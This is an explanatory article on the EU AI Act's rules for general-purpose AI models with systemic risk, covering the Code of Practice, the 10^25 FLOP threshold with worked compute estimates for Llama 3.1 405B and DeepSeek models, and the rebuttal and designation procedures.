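# General-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

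## What the law covers and who must comply

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern uses of AI. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as border control. Chapter V instead covers the large models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which other companies build their products. Every company that offers such a model in the EU has some documentation and copyright duties. The companies with the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance through its AI Office. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one detailed way of meeting the duties.

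Chapter V was a late addition to the Act. Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, recounts in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Commission made its first proposal almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. That proposal classified AI mainly by its intended use. A language model has no single use, and the negotiators ended up classifying models by capability.

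### Models, systems and providers

Under the Act, a model such as GPT-5 is a component. It becomes an AI system, such as ChatGPT, only when someone adds further parts. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act gives a user interface as an example of such a part.

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies whether the company sells access to the model or lets anyone download it. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before any release.

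The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a numerical threshold for how much generality is "significant". *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, published by the Commission, summarizes the test: a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading, so a company would need a good reason to ignore the guidelines.

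A provider is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a free release can count. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply wherever the provider is based, so they cover OpenAI in San Francisco, DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Mistral in Paris. A firm that builds an application on a model is a "downstream provider", whether it made the model itself or gets it from another company under contract.

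Chapter V applies to a company's own model even if the company sells only a chatbot built on it. When a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market, the model also counts as placed on the market, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The recital exempts models that a company uses purely internally, provided the use is not essential to any product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, but it qualifies this exemption for models with systemic risk.

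### Two layers of duty

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models. A provider must write technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices that rights holders use to opt their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

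Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and they publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds a second layer for those models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties:

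- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
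- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, but Article 55 binds the provider of a model. In practice, the provider therefore has to track what happens in products that run on its model, including those that other companies sell.

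Article 55 states the four duties in fewer than 150 words, without any figures. It does not specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is too much, or what level of security is "adequate". Providers can still be fined for breaching these duties, and the Code exists largely to supply the missing detail.

### What makes a risk systemic

The second layer depends on the phrase "systemic risk". The Act uses "risk" in its ordinary EU sense, the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a risk to be systemic. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread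 at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies make with it.

If only the most advanced models can guide a layperson through making a dangerous pathogen, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The foreseeable harm is to public health, and every application that gives access to such a model may pass the ability on. A model that often misquotes train times could inconvenience far more people, but much weaker models make the same mistake, so it would be hard to call that risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples closer to the pathogen case: lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

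The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares a model with other models and doesn't list dangerous abilities or set a fixed level of skill. If the most advanced models improve, a model that used to match them no longer does, even though it can do as much damage as before.

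Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model can be classified without anyone first showing that it is dangerous. Article 55 then requires the provider to look for risks.

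The Commission takes the view that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps). This view is consistent with the Commission's power to designate models of equivalent impact, but it is harder to reconcile with the definition in Article 3(65), because a risk that comes from the popularity of a middling model is hardly "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new scholarly commentary on Chapter V, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", and this definition seems to be one of them.

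Carey goes further and objects to the concept itself. In finance, where the term has a longer history, systemic risk means that one failure sets off others until the whole system breaks down, as in the 2008 crisis. The Act uses the term for harms that models might do to society, most of which have not happened yet. Carey thinks it stands in for uncertainty about what the models will do. He also objects that the Act sorts models into only two groups, with or without systemic risk, because he thinks a risk-based law should scale its demands to the risk. He further objects that the Act lets providers decide much of what the risk consists of.

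The wording supports the point about uncertainty, because a definition that compares models with each other doesn't measure how much harm to expect. The complaint about two groups is right about the Act, but the Code partly addresses it by calling for graded levels of risk. However, the companies are to write those levels themselves, which is the other half of Carey's complaint.

### What signing the Code does

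Independent experts drafted the Code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter to Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

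The duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. If it follows neither a code nor a standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. xAI must do this for its transparency and copyright duties.

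Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only compliance with a harmonised standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. "Presumption of conformity" is a legal term from EU product law, and it means that the authorities must presume the provider meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, and the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

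Signatories can argue that they comply with Article 55 by following the Code, an argument the Commission has already found adequate in general. The Commission can still examine whether a particular signatory followed the Code and whether doing so was enough to satisfy Article 55. A company that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the law, but it needs a different argument to show that it complies.

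Article 56, on how codes are drawn up, originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act (a formal legal measure) and give it "general validity within the Union" (original text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Parliament and Council deleted that power in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reason given in Recital 41 (Council of the EU, 2026) is that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval is not strictly necessary. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment.

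The fix left minor inconsistencies in the text. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2), but the reference should almost certainly be to Article 55(2), since Article 54 deals with the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU.

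### Dates, and what the Omnibus left alone

- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission can enforce them.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

A model released in September 2025 thus had to comply from its first day. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had to wait another year before it could demand information, access or a recall. The last date gives older models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, more time to comply.

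The Omnibus did not change any of these dates. It attracted attention mainly because it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern uses such as border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. In Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56), it replaced only Article 56(6). The consolidated version of 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus entered into force, marks no amendments in Article 51 or Article 53. The definitions of general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk also stayed the same.

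*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) makes one change outside Chapter V that matters to large developers. With some exceptions, the new Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company like OpenAI will therefore mostly answer to the same office for its models and the products it builds on them.

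### Scaling policies and the two meanings of "tier"

Before any of these duties applied, several AI companies had published their own rules, commonly known as scaling policies. In a scaling policy, a company defines levels of capability that would make a model dangerous in a specific way, such as by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets the safeguards that must be in place at each level before it goes further. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called the levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use, where more dangerous pathogens require stricter containment. In that first version, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

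The Code adopted this approach. Each signatory to the safety and security chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, Measure 4.1 requires the Framework to contain measurable risk tiers, including at least one not yet reached. The signatory uses these tiers, with a margin for error, to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The word "tier" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. People often use it for the Act's upper class of models, which is a single legal category that determines whether Article 55 applies. Companies also define their own risk tiers, usually for one kind of risk at a time. A model in the legal category can be in its provider's lowest tier for cyberattacks and in a higher one for biological weapons. If the model moves up a tier, the provider may owe stronger safeguards under its own Framework, but the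 model's legal status does not change.

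## Llama 3.1 405B and the training-compute threshold

The Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities depends only on training compute, which a developer can usually calculate by hand. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, but it is a good example because Meta has published the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish these figures.

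### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for language models of Llama's type:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

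Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This total is almost four times the threshold. The model would have passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through the run. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, gives the same total. So does the Austrian regulator RTR, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade magazine digital-magazin.de.

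The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. D includes repeated tokens. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer trained the model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

A provider can also start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. The Commission applies this formula to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, it gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. At the same utilisation, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 million chip-hours on H100s, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cross the threshold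 in a little over three weeks.

The weak point of this method is U, the chip utilization. If the chips ran at 40% instead of 50%, the true total would be a fifth lower. The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. Llama would still be above the threshold if its total were 30% lower, at about 2.7 × 10^25. But a model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 could be above or below the threshold.

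Every operation counts equally toward the threshold, whatever its numerical precision. If a developer switches to a less precise number format and runs more operations in the same chip-hours, its compute count rises accordingly.

### What goes into the total

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 covers only Llama's pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. The Act counts cumulative compute, which under one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before deployment. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Llama's legal total is therefore somewhat higher than 3.8 × 10^25.

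Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate all of it, even if it generates 100 samples and trains on only the best ten. A provider that merges several models or starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to produce those weights.

The Commission lets providers leave out:

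- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing)
- experiments that improve the model only through what the researchers learn from them
- the training of the "parent" in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during its training
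- repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation could matter a lot. Suppose a company uses a parent model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training text, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, because the parent only needs the forward pass. Training the small model adds about 5 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, although the small model learns from the output of a parent that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

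However, the company might not escape. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it says distillation makes it hard to tell where a model begins and ends. An AI Office official could argue that the small model is a version of the large one.

Neither list includes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. The compute for these attempts, including failed ones, should probably count under the general rule because the attempts serve the same purpose as private synthetic data.

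### Notification and rebuttal

The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's page *Article 52*, requires a company that now plans a model of exactly Llama's size for the EU market to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Llama itself has the later deadline for older models.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be months before it does. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run and know roughly how much compute they will use, so the Commission expects them to make an estimate before pre-training starts. A company that estimated 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations would have two weeks from then to notify, even though the model would not exist yet. The notification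 must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it. If the estimate were below the threshold, the company would have to keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life, including after release, and notify the Commission if it expected the model to cross the threshold. Companies already training a model above the threshold when the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 had until 16 August to notify.

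A provider that doesn't notify can be fined, and the Commission can put the model in the systemic-risk category by its own decision.

Under Article 52(2), the provider can attach a rebuttal to its notification, arguing that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the architecture, data and training techniques. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so, other things being equal, the provider of a model trained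 with 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations has a stronger case than the provider of one trained with 3.8 × 10^25.

A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This looks much harder, because the Commission does not accept safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason. If a model could help someone make a pathogen but the provider has trained it to refuse, the Commission considers that the risk still exists and that the refusals are part of how the provider manages it.

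The outcome of a rebuttal depends on its date, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and expects that standard to rise. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models available when it came out, and Meta could hardly have argued otherwise. Many newer models have since overtaken it, so Meta would have a much better case in 2027 than it would have had in 2024.

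Article 52 is less helpful to a provider whose model was at the frontier at notification but later fell behind. Providers can request a reassessment six months after designation, but only for models the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption could argue from the definition that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, but the article provides no procedure for doing so.

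A provider that files a rebuttal must still meet the duties of Article 55 while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. Before rejecting the rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category, and the extra duties have applied since it first met the condition. A provider that waited for the decision before starting its risk assessment would therefore already be in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been wrong. The Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

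Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not require it to publish rebuttals or its decisions on them. The only public sign of a successful rebuttal might therefore be the model's absence from the list.

### Where 10^25 came from

The threshold dates from the 2023 negotiations. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021, describes how the rules developed. In late 2022, the member states agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. In June 2023, Parliament proposed a separate, tiered regime for "foundation models", then a common name for large general-purpose models. The final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission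 ended that December with the present two layers of duty.

Very few models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts four. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of the year, with 5 × 10^25. The threshold was thus a little below GPT-4's training compute and above that of almost every other model on the market. The negotiators probably wanted to cover GPT-4, its first rivals and whatever came after them. This would fit the European Commission's emphasis on the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

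### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and another 22 that it thinks fall below that threshold but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher.

The estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Where developers publish too little, Epoch often infers compute from a model's benchmark scores by comparing them with those of models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Six models on the list, including Mistral Large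 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, are within 20% of the threshold, and only their developers can know for certain whether they exceed it.

The list also includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo). They may well count as general-purpose models, because the Commission's test for generality also covers text-to-video models.

Kumar and Manning, from the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast how the number of models above the threshold will grow. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold per year, a weighted average of 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and 6.3-fold from the historical growth in training compute. They assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different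 sizes, based on a fairly stable pattern from 2017 to 2023 in which each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much compute in total. They run the simulation 1,000 times, varying the share that goes to the largest model, mostly between 5% and 50%.

The table gives the median results of Kumar and Manning, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
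| Above 10^25 FLOP, total at year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total at year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

For the end of 2024, their model gives 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch had found 24. This is a reasonable check, although they had fixed the size of the largest 2024 model to match the data. Their other check, that the intervals contain all the observed counts for 2020 to 2023, is weaker because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Epoch's count of 33 models in mid-2025 is about halfway between the medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, which is consistent with the forecast.

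Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from about 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. The agreement is encouraging, but both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, which misses many models that are neither famous nor expensive. The medians are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

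These counts cover models worldwide. The AI Office will supervise a different number, because some of these models will never reach the EU market and a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider.

### Does a fixed number catch ordinary models?

Critics of the threshold argue that it captures more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, and the compute figures support this. In 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP had used a fifth as much compute as the largest model in the world. By February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model at the threshold had used about a fiftieth as much. The compute needed to reach the threshold is also getting easier to obtain. According to Epoch's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

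This complaint has force because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it does not read that definition as a fixed level. A fixed amount of compute cannot match a changing level for long. If the forecast of 77 models for the end of 2026 is about right, most of them can hardly "match or exceed" the most advanced.

A defender of the fixed threshold can reply that a model doesn't become safer because a rival releases a better one. Training methods also improve, so a developer can probably train a more capable model with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 than OpenAI could in 2023. On this view, the threshold should stay where it is or even come down. This seems right as a matter of safety, but it is an argument for a different definition from the one in the Act. Kumar and Manning leave the choice between fixed and relative thresholds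 open because it depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance to the frontier.

The rebuttal procedure is a poor answer to the complaint. Parliament and Council wrote it for exceptions, so if half the models above the threshold deserve to be exempted, the threshold is in the wrong place. The procedure also requires each provider to prove its case while already subject to the full set of duties.

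The complaint is weaker when it concerns the burden of compliance. Twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company with five models above the threshold can use much of the same risk management for all of them. The burden is heaviest for a smaller developer that has just crossed the threshold, and for the AI Office, which has to read the documents on every model.

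Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would offset growth in the number of models above it for about two years. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, almost the same number as exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the count will rise after that.

A threshold relative to the largest model would continue to cover about 15 new models a year, but companies would have trouble applying it. A developer can calculate its own compute before training begins but not a rival's, and outside estimates such as Epoch's have wide error margins. The AI Office would have to regularly announce a reference figure based on notifications that companies regard as trade secrets.

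### The Commission's duty to update

The negotiators foresaw that the threshold would become outdated. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law on its own, unless Parliament or the Council objects. "Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" gives the Commission considerable discretion over when the duty applies.

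Article 51(3) names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could call for a change to the threshold. Better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a certain level of ability. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission may move the threshold in either direction. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators, so that compute would no longer have to be the only measure.

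Pressure to revise the threshold began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

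In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission keeps to that order, it may well change the threshold before it develops a better measure than compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

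The European Commission says on its page about these duties that the threshold is "currently under review". It does not appear to have published a draft delegated act, and the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 after the Omnibus took effect.

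## DeepSeek-R1 and designation below the threshold

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek reported mathematics and coding scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available. R1 is far below the compute threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it. The Commission can still designate such models as having systemic risk by a decision under Article 51(1)(b).

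### R1 and its successors in FLOP

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its general language model of December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The P in the compute formula is therefore the number of active parameters, 37 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The pre-training compute is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, although R1 is much better at mathematics. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 used additional compute. It would have needed twice as much as the pre-training to bring the total to 10^25, and it almost certainly used far less.

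DeepSeek's 2026 models show how the case has developed, because the company publishes both inputs to the formula. The figures in the table, except those for V3, come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The compute figures are calculated with the formula and cover only pre-training.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
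|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

A model with 49 billion active parameters, such as V4-Pro, crosses the threshold when it is trained on about 34 trillion tokens. V4-Pro was trained on about one trillion fewer. Mistral reports the same number of active parameters for its Large 4, so whether that model crosses the threshold depends on how much text it was trained on.

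V4-Pro may well be above the threshold in law. Its pre-training falls only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short, a gap DeepSeek would close by generating and training on about 760 billion more tokens (at eight operations per active parameter for each token). DeepSeek also trained separate specialists, for example in mathematics and coding, before training a single model to imitate them. It can leave out the specialists' training if they count as "parents" in distillation, but must include it if they count as versions of the same model, as the Commission's rule on shared pre-training runs suggests.

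### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

To designate a model, the Commission must find that it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". The criteria are unweighted, and a recital calls for an overall assessment, so a model can presumably be designated without meeting all of them.

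Criterion (a) is the number of parameters. R1 has 671 billion, well above Llama's 405 billion. Anyone can check this because R1's weights are public, whereas the Commission would have to ask the provider of a closed model. The annex doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters, and the two numbers differ greatly for a mixture-of-experts model like R1. R1 is smaller than many models from 2023 if only active parameters count.

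Criterion (b) is the quality or size of the data set. R1's data set has 14.8 trillion tokens, close to Llama's 15.6 trillion. Quality is harder to establish, because the training summary that every provider must publish will show the Commission roughly where the text came from but not how carefully the company filtered it.

Training compute appears again as criterion (c). The Commission may also infer it from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training, which helps when a provider publishes nothing. This criterion weighs against designating R1, as it will for nearly every candidate, since a model trained with enough compute would already be in the category.

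Under criterion (d), the Commission considers the model's inputs and outputs. R1 handles only text, so the criterion adds little. It could matter a great deal for a model that works with biological sequences, which the annex names as an example. Such a model might be among the most capable of its kind with a small fraction of a chatbot's compute, though it would first have to qualify as general-purpose.

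The best argument for designating R1 comes from the annex's criterion (e), benchmarks and evaluations, which includes the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission can start from published results and, for an open-weight model, run its own tests without the provider's help. R1 was near the top in mathematics and coding when it came out. Its autonomy was less impressive, since DeepSeek conceded that R1 was worse than V3 at calling external tools.

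Criterion (f) is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. The Commission must presume that it does when a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption satisfies only one of the seven criteria, while a model above 10^25 FLOP enters the category unless its provider rebuts the presumption based on compute.

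If customers can use a model only through the provider's own service, the provider can count its business users from its accounts. R1's users are harder to count because firms can download the weights without registering with anyone, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also offered the model to their own customers. If a model counts as "made available" to every business that could select it from a cloud catalogue, R1 easily passed 10,000, and so did many unremarkable models. If only DeepSeek's own business customers count, DeepSeek's records would show whether R1 reached that number.

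Criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, has no set threshold. DeepSeek's chatbot app briefly topped the download charts in early 2025, so R1 would probably have scored high on it too. The evidence would again be account numbers, checked against download statistics and surveys.

In early 2025 there was therefore a decent case for designating R1, based on its capabilities and probable reach. But Chapter V did not apply until August 2025, and because R1 was released before then, it has until August 2027 to comply. By that time it will not match the most advanced models, except perhaps in number of users. DeepSeek itself estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that even the much newer V4-Pro, in its strongest reasoning mode, trails the frontier by about three to six months.

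The Commission would also lack the technical documentation it would want when deciding whether an open-source model poses systemic risk, because such models are exempt from the documentation requirement until they are placed in that category. It can request information from providers, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) names DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office will monitor. DeepSeek is also open enough that its published papers already contain much of the information the Commission would need.

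### From an alert to the public list

The Commission can open a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the panel's appointment in June 2026 and listed model classification among the panel's subjects. There was therefore no panel to send an alert when the duties for providers began in August 2025.

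The scientific panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The panel doesn't have to prove its suspicion. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider. The panel can add information it has gathered itself.

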